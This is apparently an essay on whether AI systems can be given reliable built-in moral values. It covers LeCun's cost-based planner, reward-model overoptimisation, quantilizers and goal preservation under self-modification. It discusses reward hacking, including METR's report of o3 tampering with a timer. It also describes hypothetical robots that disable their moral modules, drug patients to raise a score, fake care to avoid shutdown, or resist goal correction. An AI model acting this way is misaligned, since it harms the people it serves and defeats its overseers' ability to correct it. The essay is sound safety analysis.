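Another argument is that the content might be fairly compact. Anything inborn in human morality has to come from the genome, which is about 3.1 billion letters long. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits to record, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. That is slightly more than a CD-ROM holds. Most of the genome probably does very little. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection is preserving only about 8% of it, which would be roughly 64 megabytes. This also has to cover everything else we inherit, such as how to build our organs.

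Steven Byrnes, whose account of compassion relies on a few inborn circuits, makes a much lower guess for the brain's inborn drives. He thinks they would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode (a program written in near-English), or perhaps the low thousands, and that only a fraction of those lines would be relevant to building an AI. Quintin Pope similarly writes in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that human value formation "is not that complex".

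This is compatible with nearly everything Yudkowsky says. The genome limits how much can be inborn, but not what eighty years of life can add. The old woman's opinions about her pills, her letters and her sister aren't in her DNA. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky restricts his claim to an AI that has to do the right thing without looking at humans again after its makers finish it. A short recipe for forming values works by looking at humans for years, so it could produce values that would take a very long description to write down.

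A short recipe may also be hard to find. A twelve-character password takes up only twelve bytes, but a burglar could spend his whole life guessing and never find it. Byrnes says that nobody knows what the lines of pseudocode are, and that knowing them would make him feel better but not optimistic overall. The lines could also be as fragile as any other list of values, as the friend-or-enemy setting in his theory suggests.

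If Byrnes is right about the recipe's size, writing it would be a much smaller job than writing out a whole morality. But the recipe doesn't reliably produce good people, a drawback it shares with Pope's plan to copy human childhood.

### A machine that can answer moral questions

Developers of language models got moral content into machines without finding Byrnes's lines, by training the models on enormous amounts of human writing. The models picked up human moral judgement along with everything else. For example, a chatbot asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building doesn't suggest blowing up the building.

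Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that researchers at MIRI should consider alignment easier than they once did. He thought progress had been made on what he calls the value identification problem, which is to give designers something they can consult to learn how good or bad any given outcome is. Even a machine that understood human values perfectly might not meet this need, because it could lie or say nothing. Barnett thought GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was on the way to solving the problem about as well as an ordinary person could, but he didn't say that it cared about human values.

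That would be useful to someone designing a moral module. The care robot's makers could replace their definition of harm with a language model that rates each plan, much as Pan's team did with its artificial conscience. Models have improved much since GPT-4, so this part of Barnett's case is stronger now than when he made it.

Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting it to want those things. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it means more has to get into the machine's preferences, and makes it easier to get wrong. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* complaining that people were misrepresenting it on this point.

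The older documents that Barnett quotes partly support both him and Yudkowsky. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda says that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals might not pursue them. It compares such a system to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and carry on using contraception. So Yudkowsky's side was already distinguishing between knowing and caring before GPT-4 appeared.

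But MIRI also treated specification as a serious problem. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk he discussed the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room while filling a cauldron for Mickey Mouse. He said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded in the discussion under Barnett's post that the group should have been more explicit about inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the intended goal.

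Barnett seems to be right that one part of the problem turned out easier than MIRI had suggested, but it is less clear how much that helps. One critic objected that a designer could always have had the robot dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, which also takes very little code, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, since a language model can read the robot's plans and rate thousands of them a minute, and a stranger on the phone can't. But neither one helps unless the robot does what it recommends.

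### Why caring might be harder than knowing

Another comment in the same discussion gives a reason to expect trouble here: reality "bites back" against false beliefs, but not against bad goals. If the robot thinks silence always means sleep, it will make bad predictions about breathing, appetite and when the doctor will call, and training on any of those will push it towards the truth. But a robot that wants the woman's savings can predict her breathing just as accurately. So a system that gets better at almost anything will tend to acquire better beliefs, while someone has to aim specifically for good goals.

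Barnett's defenders answered that developers decide what training punishes. They can penalise a robot for grabbing the woman's wrist as easily as for mispredicting her breathing, so training can discourage bad conduct as well as bad predictions. That is true, and it is presumably why today's chatbots are mostly polite and helpful.

Making a system care about values is hard because training acts on what the system does. Imagine two robots that both sit patiently with a woman when she refuses her pill. One wants her to be all right, while the other wants to stay switched on and has worked out that families return rough robots to the shop. Both get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the first over the second. They would behave differently only if the second robot found that it could stay on without pleasing anybody.

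But if good behaviour can't show whether a system cares, anyone who claims it doesn't also needs other evidence. Another commenter asked what evidence anyone had for saying that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences, and the replies mostly relied on how differently it works from a brain.

*Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* applies that line of thought to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. People evolved to care about relatives who shared many of their genes, and because human brains are similar, a friend's despair produces something like despair in them. Anthropic trained Claude to predict what a caring character would say. This difference is a good reason to expect that a model's concern for people, if it has any, could fail in different situations from ours. It doesn't prove that the model has no concern, since different processes can produce the same result.

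Yudkowsky and Soares are more tentative about current systems than the slogan "it knows but doesn't care" suggests. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, another page on their book's website, they guess that in mid-2025 it didn't quite make sense to talk about a model's preferences. They suspect the behaviour came from something more like a "giant context-dependent tangle of mechanisms". If so, the models had no hidden goal behind their good behaviour, though they may not have had a settled good goal either.

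Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book isn't filled with evidence for the claim in its title. The same complaint applies to the story of the two robots, which shows only that training *could* produce the wrong one.

Vojta Kovarik, who sided with Yudkowsky in the 2023 discussion, framed the disagreement more usefully. He was willing to say that language models already care about our preferences, but argued that what matters is whether powerful systems will care *robustly*. They would need to have no competing aims, extend the caring correctly to new situations, and keep it when they search much harder for ways to get what they want. Researchers can test for at least some of these properties without first deciding what caring is.

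If the module is a language model that rates plans, the content of its values is now fairly good by ordinary human standards, but the other conditions are no easier to meet than before.

### What if our own values are wrong?

Ordinary human standards may not be good enough. Anything that learns its morality from people will learn their mistakes. Drawing on evolutionary debunking arguments, Dale and Saad think human values could contain very large mistakes.

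Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone once slipped you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. In a debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. Selection favoured moral feelings that helped our ancestors have surviving children, whether or not those feelings were true. So when something seems obviously right to us, that is poor evidence that it is right. The philosopher François Jaquet, for example, argues that people rank humans above other animals because of a general tendency to favour their own group, and that the ranking is therefore unjustified.

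In its most sweeping versions, the argument would leave engineers with nothing to put in a module, since it would also undermine any replacement values. Dale and Saad consider these versions the least plausible. They take narrower ones more seriously, and point out that an argument with even a reasonable chance of being right should make an engineer less confident in the values it attacks.

One response is that moral truths depend on human attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. The odd history of table manners doesn't show that we are wrong about them. Dale and Saad reply that this protects our values less than it seems to, because if what is right depends on what people would accept after careful reflection, people might reject some values once they learned where those values came from.

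A capable AI could also come across these arguments by itself and change its values. If its makers tried to keep them out of its training data, it might notice the gap and conclude that somebody was hiding a good reason to change. If they taught it to accept only the sound arguments, it might apply the lesson too broadly. For example, after learning to discount the human bias against animals as favouritism, it might discount love of friends and family for the same reason.

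Dale and Saad think it is safer to err on the side of changing too little, because accepting a bad debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while accepting a good one won't make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree. As a test, they propose setting up three copies of GPT-4 as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. The experimenters would show all three fake evidence that evolution, rather than any moral truth, explains our belief that early death is bad. Then they would ask the three to vote on a hypothetical proposal to kill someone in return for a slightly bigger budget, which any one of them could block.

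The safety of this arrangement depends on how different the members are. Suppose a bad argument fools each of them 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, it fools all three about once in 8,000 attempts. If they always fail together, it fools all three once in 20. Three copies of one model with different instructions would probably often fail together, which is presumably why Dale and Saad also suggest varying the training data and the design. They also admit that a parliament is a bad idea where doing nothing is dangerous, as in motorway driving, and the same would be true when a woman is lying on her kitchen floor.

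The parliament does have one clear advantage over a fixed module, because people can replace members that turn out to be wrong. Muehlhauser and Helm also worry that writing values into a machine would freeze moral progress at that point. They would rather have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. They leave open whose values it should start from and whether different people's answers would converge.

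Changes in medical ethics show why permanently fixing an AI's values could be harmful. In 1961 Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Most of them thought they were being kind. When Dennis Novack and colleagues asked doctors similar questions in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell. A care robot whose conscience was fixed in 1961, even by the most humane doctors its makers could find, would still be lying to a patient about her test results. Its makers could avoid this by letting somebody update the conscience, but whoever had that access could also corrupt it, and that person might be a nephew who wants the patient's house.

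## What happens when a planner is steered by a fixed moral score?

A harm score that reflects good values helps the old woman only if it determines what the robot does. In the pill example, the robot grabbed her wrist when the weight on harm was 1 and waited when it was 2. The most detailed design for giving built-in values this kind of control over an AI's actions comes from Yann LeCun. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning.

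### How LeCun's machine decides

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a machine with six parts. Perception estimates the current state of the world, the world model predicts what will happen next, and the actor proposes actions. The cost module puts a number on how bad each state is, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. The sixth part, the configurator, adjusts the others to suit the task. To plan, the machine runs through a loop:

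1. Perception estimates the present state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it settles on a cheap plan.
6. The machine carries out the first action or two, looks at the world again and starts over.

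Control engineers have planned in roughly this way for decades. LeCun wants the machine to learn its world model, and he wants its behaviour to come from the cost:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

Here s is a state, either real or predicted. IC is the intrinsic cost, a weighted sum of fixed drives with weights u. TC is a trained critic, which learns from stored memories to predict future intrinsic cost, so that the machine doesn't have to simulate the whole future. LeCun's suggested drives include pain when a joint is overloaded, hunger when the battery is low, curiosity, enjoyment of human company and praise, and discomfort at human pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a penalty for breaking hard-coded behavioural constraints. LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must never change, or the machine could drift towards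 bad behaviour. The intrinsic cost is the closest part of his design to a moral module.

For example, suppose the care robot's battery is low one night when the woman gets up to go to the bathroom (the figures are invented). The robot compares the total penalty of two plans over the next two steps. If it walks beside her, hunger adds 3 and then 5, and her pain adds nothing, for a total of 8. If it goes to its charger, hunger adds 3 and then 0, but the risk of a fall adds 2 in each step, for a total of 7. The robot picks the lower total and goes to the charger. If the weight on her pain were doubled, the charger plan would total 11 and the robot would walk with her.

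The critic could also change the decision. If the robot remembers a fall that left her on the floor until morning, the critic might add 6 to the charger plan, and the robot would stay with her even at the old weight. A robot that has never seen her fall would have no such memory to learn from.

The drives are fixed, but the configurator sets their weights, so their influence can change. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the machine's basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails. He therefore prefers a simple change of weights, but even that is enough to send the robot to its charger. He also calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to choose subgoals. Designers could fix the guardrail weights as well, but they would then have to find numbers that work in every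 situation the robot meets.

The machine can also bypass the score by acting out of habit. Planning is slow, and the machine can plan only one task at a time, so LeCun has it train quick reactions that copy the results of its planning. These reactions use neither the world model nor the score. A robot that has planned its way across the kitchen a hundred times will eventually cross it without planning. If the woman's great-grandson is crawling on the floor, nothing rates the movement for harm before the robot makes it.

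### Safe by construction

LeCun has since made stronger claims for the design, promising safety "by design, not by fine-tuning" in the slides of a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). The slides divide the cost into a task objective and fixed "guardrail objectives" that "ensure safety". The task objective applies to where a plan ends up, and the guardrails apply to every predicted state along the way. A plan in which the robot delivers the pill on time but knocks the woman over in the hall would therefore be penalized for the fall. The guardrails also apply at every level of planning, from choosing an airline for a trip to Paris down to hailing a taxi.

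When Hinton proposed maternal instincts in August 2025, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes his LinkedIn post, which calls for hardwiring AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". He considered two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, but also wanted many simpler ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists two of these: not running people over, and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a session in which he said such systems would be safe by construction, with a risk comparable to that of airplanes.

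A guardrail could be a hard limit or a penalty that the machine weighs against success at the task. With a hard limit, the machine rejects any plan that breaks the guardrail, however good the plan is otherwise. The phrase "subject to guardrails" suggests a hard limit, but in the Harvard slides the machine looks for actions that minimise all the objectives together, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the penalty. Such a machine isn't safe by construction, because it will do almost any harm if the task is important enough. LeCun's two essential guardrails can also conflict with each other, for example when the woman's nephew orders the robot to lock her in her room.

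LeCun is no more worried now than he was then. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed him for *Fortune* about a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that are supposed to contain such agents. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the incidents. But an agent that follows its objective and breaks into another company along the way is very close to what critics fear from a machine that minimises a cost function. Sandboxes also control an agent from the outside, whereas LeCun's guardrails are supposed to make the machine safe from the inside.

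LeCun told a forum in Seoul on October 12 that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets, 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take control. He has argued before that AI safety, like turbojet safety, comes from engineers building the system, finding faults and refining it, rather than from anyone "solving" it. His new company, AMI Labs, is building world models for industry, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, so he may get to try this approach with his own design.

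### Nobody has written the score

The most detailed critique is Steven Byrnes's *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). Byrnes, whose two-part picture of the brain has a lot in common with LeCun's machine, accepts that such a machine might turn out kind and controllable. But somebody would first have to work out what code to put into the intrinsic cost, and LeCun's paper addresses that question in only a few phrases.

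Some of the drives that LeCun does list would set the machine against the people around it. A robot that dislikes hunger has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it from its charger, either by charming its owners or by finding a power supply they don't control. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons. Byrnes argues that removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be essential for the machine to learn anything, and almost any goal, even designing a better solar cell, is easier to reach with more power and nobody able to interfere. He also rejects the suggestion that we should simply treat the machines well, since being kind to a sociopath doesn't usually make him kind in return.

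The friendlier drives need a way to recognise joy and pain. LeCun doesn't give one, so Byrnes guesses what he has in mind. The makers could pay people to watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. They would combine the ratings into one score, which pain would lower, and train a network to predict that score for any new frame. Then they would freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

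The robot could strap people into beds and put them on morphine and heroin drips, and in their delirium they might keep thanking it for leaving the drips on. It would get top marks on the first four questions, and nobody would seem to be in pain. An ordinary afternoon with the old woman, who is sometimes bored and not always grateful, would score lower.

Byrnes thinks some failure of this general kind is likely, though he doesn't say that the machine would necessarily start buying heroin. A person can know that heroin would feel wonderful and still not want any. A machine that had never tried the drips might not want them either, but Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that.

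His technical reason is that the network learned from ordinary scenes, so its ratings of very unusual ones are unreliable. The critic has the same weakness because it learned from the machine's past experience. The machine searches for whatever scores well, so it is more likely to find these errors than if it came across them only by chance. In one of his examples, a robot that likes watching films of happy people starts editing films itself. It discovers that a strange texture in the picture raises the score, and it plays the result on a loop. This is fairly harmless until somebody wants to switch the film off, because the robot may resist.

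A defender of LeCun could say that every part of the 2022 paper is sketchy because it presents a vision rather than a detailed design. Byrnes replies that if biologists published a plan to create a new intelligent species and left the question of whether it would care about humans for later, we would want them to stop and answer that question first. I think this is a little harsh for a paper written to invite comments. It is a much better reply to the later claims, since nobody can know that a machine is safe by construction before deciding how to construct the part that makes it safe.

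### An altruism controller

Roman Leventov, who also writes about alignment, replied to Byrnes that a modified version of the design might work. He suggested adding an Altruism Controller to track how much of each plan's appeal comes from social drives and how much from selfish ones such as hunger. Selfish drives would normally dominate small decisions, like how to move an arm without wasting power, while social drives should dominate the plan for the day. If a day's plan suddenly owed most of its appeal to battery charge, the controller would make the machine reconsider it.

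This would probably catch the robot that left the woman for its charger. But it might well miss the plan that leaves people drugged in their beds, because that plan's appeal comes almost entirely from the social drives. The controller checks the balance between the drives, and here the social drives themselves are wrong. Leventov would also have the controller react to unfamiliar situations, which might help if the machine recognised the situation as unfamiliar and had something better to fall back on.

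He also proposed adding parts to the critic to judge whether a plan shows good reasoning in ethics, psychology and other fields. Byrnes answered that he had no idea what code would do this, even if the machine had to satisfy only one opinionated person. Leventov admitted that the plan would need an enormous amount of new science and that he couldn't offer an ironclad guarantee, but said the other practical approaches couldn't either. He also thought that a machine with conflicting motives might be safer than a perfectly obedient one, which could do terrible things for a bad owner.

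Another reader of the critique pointed out that the intrinsic cost probably takes its input from the descriptions that perception and the world model produce, not directly from the camera images. Byrnes replied that these descriptions seem to change as the machine learns, and that he didn't see how a module that can't change could interpret them. The frozen predictor in the care robot had the same problem. One proposal is to keep the upper levels of the world model almost fixed between releases, and to update them together with the cost. That might work, but the robot would be slow to learn new concepts, and its makers would have to get the moral part right again with every release.

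### The best of 1,000 plans

Even a fairly good score can mislead a planner that searches hard. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. For instance, a hospital judged by its waiting times may shorten its waiting list without treating anyone sooner.

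A small calculation shows how much damage this can do. Let the robot consider 1,000 plans, each with a true value for the woman, and let its score be slightly wrong about each:

score = true value + error

High scores are good here, whereas LeCun's machine minimizes cost, but the mathematics is the same. In this example, the true values and the errors are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average plan is worth 0, and a plan worth 2 is better than about 98% of the others.

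The highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 4.6 on average, but the plan that gets it will be worth only about 2.3. A plan comes top partly because it is good and partly because the score flatters it. When values and errors are equally spread, each accounts for half of the winning score. The general rule for bell curves like these is

expected true value = score × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. A robot that could see the true values would find a plan worth about 3.2, so the errors cost the woman nearly a third of what she could have had. That is a real loss, but the chosen plan is still better than about 99% of the alternatives.

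If the errors are spread three times as widely as the true values, their variance is 9, and only a tenth of any score reflects true value. The winner scores about 10 and has a true value of about 1.0.

Very large errors are almost impossible under a bell curve, but a heavy-tailed distribution produces a few enormous errors among many modest ones. In the Cauchy distribution, a standard example, about one error in 300 is greater than 100. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans then typically scores in the hundreds, nearly all of it error. Its true value averages less than 0.01, about the same as that of a plan picked at random.

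The effect of searching harder depends on the kind of error in the score. The table shows the average true value of the winning plan.

| Plans considered | Errors as spread as the true values | Errors three times as spread | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 | less than 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 1.5 | practically 0 |

If the score's errors follow a bell curve, more search keeps helping, though by less and less. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a little search helps, but a lot of search eliminates the benefit. Byrnes's example looks more like the heavy-tailed case, because the score is roughly right about ordinary rooms and very wrong about a room full of drugged people.

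This makes LeCun's comparison with jets less reassuring. Engineers could test the robot for years with a planner that considers ten plans at a time, fix every fault they found, and then install a faster planner with the same harm score. The new planner would find errors in the score that the old one never reached.

The calculation could also understate how well the robot does. If true values have heavy tails too, some plans are extraordinarily good, and a very high score is better evidence that the robot has found one. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent of the true values. If the score is instead most accurate for the best plans, the robot will do better than the table shows.

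### What happens with real reward models

Language models let researchers measure this effect. Some systems generate many answers and have a separate network choose the best. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun calls this a "very primitive form" of the search he has in mind. The separate network is often a reward model, which engineers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Like the harm score, it stands in for what people really want.

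In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI tested what happens when a system searches hard for answers that a reward model scores highly. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true value. They trained smaller reward models on those scores, then chose the answers that the smaller models scored highest. As they searched harder, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true value rose at first, then levelled off and often fell.

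For choosing the best of n answers, they found that the gain in true value fitted a simple formula:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's usual answers. For the best of n answers, d is √(log n − (n − 1)/n), which is about 2.4 when n is 1,000. α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly errors offset that improvement. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, allowed more search before the gain began to shrink.

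These results were worse than those in the table's bell-curve columns, where the true value never falls, but much better than those in the heavy-tailed column. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, proves that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer that the reward model overrates by an enormous amount. Its average reward would be huge and its penalty tiny, while its answers would be no better than before.

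They also examined some publicly available reward models, and the errors appeared to be light-tailed. Their theorem is therefore a warning about future scores, some of which they expected to have heavy-tailed errors.

Two papers from 2025 support Gao's findings. Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that using an imperfect reward model to choose the best of N answers makes the answers worse once N is large enough. Hadi Khalaf and colleagues also described quality rising and then falling as N grows, and offered a way to estimate the peak so that a system can stop there.

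That June, the testing organisation METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suspected that the main reason for the difference was that o3 could see how the research tasks would be scored. In one of them, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster but tampered with the timer instead. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this sort of thing was what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

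LeCun's actor would have even more information about its score, because every part of his machine is differentiable. The actor can therefore calculate how a small change in its actions would change the cost, and it uses the result to improve its plans. Researchers have used the same kind of calculation since 2013 to find tiny changes to a picture that make a network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. A planner that can do this calculation doesn't have to find the harm score's errors by chance among 1,000 random plans.

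### Protecting the score

The simplest protection is to search less. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a "quantilizer", which takes a set of ordinary plans and picks one at random from the top-scoring 10%, for example. If the score's errors vary as much as the true values do, the chosen plan would be worth about 1.2 on average, roughly half as much as the best-scoring of 1,000 plans. With heavy-tailed errors, it would be worth about 0.3, while the best-scoring plan would be worth practically nothing.

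A quantilizer also limits how often things go badly wrong. A plan from the top tenth can be disastrous at most ten times as often as an ordinary plan. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is disastrous, the limit is one in 1,000, whatever the errors in the score. But at that limit, a care robot that makes 200 risky choices a day could cause a disaster every five days on average. The ordinary plans would have to be extremely safe, and it isn't clear where the designers would get them for a task nobody has done before. The robot's owners would also be tempted to make it choose from a smaller top fraction whenever they wanted better results.

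Another approach is to make the planner cautious when it is uncertain. LeCun's machine can do some of this, because it can favor plans whose predicted costs vary less and, according to his Harvard slides, plan for the worst case. But his worst case concerns what might happen in the world. The robot would account for the chance that the woman trips on the rug, but not for the chance that its fixed cost is wrong about how bad a morphine drip is.

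Designers could add that second kind of doubt by training several harm scores and using only the most pessimistic. Thomas Coste and colleagues tried this with reward models in 2023 and found that it practically eliminated the decline when choosing the best of many answers. Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the models often make the same mistakes. If all the people who label the robot's videos take a smile as a sign of happiness, every network trained on their labels will probably rate the drips as harmless.

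The last option is to turn the guardrails into limits, so that the planner must reject any plan they flag as harmful, however well it does the task. This gives the moral module a veto but doesn't correct its errors. Suppose that one plan in 100 is dangerous, that the guardrail catches 99% of those, and that the dangerous plans are the quickest way to do the job, as forcing the pill into the woman's mouth was. Of 1,000 plans, about ten will be dangerous, and there is about a 10% chance that the guardrail will miss at least one. Of 100,000 plans, about 1,000 will be dangerous and the guardrail will miss about ten, and the planner will almost certainly choose one of those ten.

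Limits work better when they apply to something a sensor can measure. A cap on the force of the robot's arm would protect the woman's wrist under almost any plan, and LeCun's rule about kitchen knives could be nearly as reliable if the robot is good at detecting people. He is probably right that engineers can make many such rules dependable. Empathy and submission to humans are different, because no sensor measures whether the woman agreed to take her pill or the robot wore her down until she stopped objecting.

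## Would the module survive learning and self-modification?

A good harm score protects the woman only as long as it stays in the robot and continues to affect what the robot does. The robot will keep learning for years, its makers will send it updates, and a much more capable version might rewrite its own software. Whether the module survives these changes depends largely on whether the goals of the rest of the system favor keeping it.

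### Wanted or restrained

In the pill example, forcing the pill into the woman's mouth scored 10 for the medicine and waiting scored 6. Suppose a robot has a planner that scores plans only by the medicine, and a separate module that forbids force. The planner learns that it can disable the module, with a penalty of 2 for time and effort (the figures here are invented too). Disabling the module and forcing the pill scores 10 − 2 = 8, which is higher than the 6 for waiting, so the robot disables the module and forces the pill.

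The makers could embed the module more deeply, so that disabling it takes 5 points off the robot's score. Forcing the pill on a single evening would then score only 5, and the robot would wait. But the robot loses those points only once, and it gives her a pill every evening. Forcing the pill scores 4 points a day more than waiting, or 1,460 over a year, so a planner that looks a year ahead would accept a loss of almost 1,460 points to disable the module.

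If the prohibition is instead part of the planner's own goal, which deducts 50 for forcing a pill on her, disabling the module and using force scores 10 − 2 − 50 = −42. The robot waits, and it would still wait if someone gave it the module's off switch.

A moral module could either supply the system's goals or restrain a system that has other goals. If it supplies the goals, building it requires solving the whole value-loading problem, so the module isn't a shortcut. If it restrains the system, the system has a reason to remove it. A restraint can still be useful on a system too limited to remove it, but it becomes less dependable as the system becomes more capable, and the magic moral module is supposed to work at any level of capability.

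Making the system dislike tampering doesn't obviously help. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, considers making a machine feel sick at the thought of changing its own code. He expects a capable machine to treat the nausea as a problem to solve. It could build another program to do what it can't bring itself to do, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and change only that.

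### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro is more encouraging about values that the machine really holds. A change to its goals would affect everything it does afterwards, and it has to judge that change by the goals it has now. A machine that loves books would see that if it came to enjoy burning them, it would burn many of them, so it would protect its love of books. A robot that cared about the woman would protect that care in the same way.

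Bostrom makes the same argument, and both think it applies even to an agent whose desires are completely unknown. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines this claim using an imaginary agent called Sia. He finds that Sia would tend to preserve her desires even if they were chosen at random, but he doesn't find the general tendency to acquire resources that Bostrom also predicts.

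Omohundro describes three exceptions, two of which he considers unlikely: a goal that refers to the machine's own stored goals, and a goal that takes up so much memory that deleting part of it is worthwhile. In the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, a machine might give itself a real desire for revenge and show it to its enemies, because a threat is more believable from someone who would enjoy carrying it out. People also change their values on purpose. A couple may decide to have a child knowing that they will come to love someone who doesn't exist yet.

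Omohundro's argument also gives a reason to worry about a separate module. He expects the first powerful systems to have goals that are only implicit in their algorithms, and to try to make those goals explicit and remove inconsistencies before changing anything else. His example of an inconsistency is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes its resources travelling in circles. A system might treat a moral module that keeps overruling its planner as a similar inconsistency. To form one consistent set of goals, it would have to decide how much weight to give the module, and it could choose a weight its makers would not want.

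### Three ways to judge a change

Does a machine have to judge a change by its present goals? Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that it depends on how its designers define success. In their model, each action affects the world and can also change the agent's goals or its way of choosing actions. The agent receives a score between 0 and 1 at every step and tries to maximise

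u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where u is the score at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less.

For the care robot, let u measure how good each day is for the woman, and let γ be 0.9. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, a steady 0.6 a day is worth 6. Suppose the robot finds a command that would replace its goal with one that always gives the top score. It would then neglect her, and each of her days would be worth 0.1 by the original goal. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, each of which would value the command differently.

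| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its future choices to come from | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goals it will have then | its present self | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present goals | its present self | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present goals | its changed self | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic robot uses the command because every day will be perfect by its new goal. The ignorant robot doesn't realise that the change will affect what it does, so it sees no difference and may ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic robot understands that the change would make it stop looking after her, so it refuses.

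Everitt and colleagues proved that, in their model, if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly by its original goals, every later version of it will do the same in the situations it actually reaches. This holds even though the agent can change itself in any way at any time, and it doesn't require a penalty for self-modification.

A realistic agent protects whatever goals it has, including mistaken ones. If its designers got the goals wrong and try to correct them, it will resist. A care robot with the conscience of a Chicago doctor in 1961 would defend its practice of lying to patients about cancer. Even a robot whose goals are supposed to improve as it gets to know the woman may have a reason to freeze them early, because its future goals look mistaken when judged by its current ones. So persistence is good only if the goals are already right or if they include wanting to be corrected.

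### Small mistakes that grow

The guarantee also requires an agent that never chooses badly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that make small mistakes. Their agent's plan may fall short of the best possible total by up to ε, and it discounts the future as before. By step t, changes it has made to itself could have reduced the total discounted value it can expect from then on by as much as

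ε/γ^(t−1)

The loss can't exceed the most that any agent could obtain, which is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

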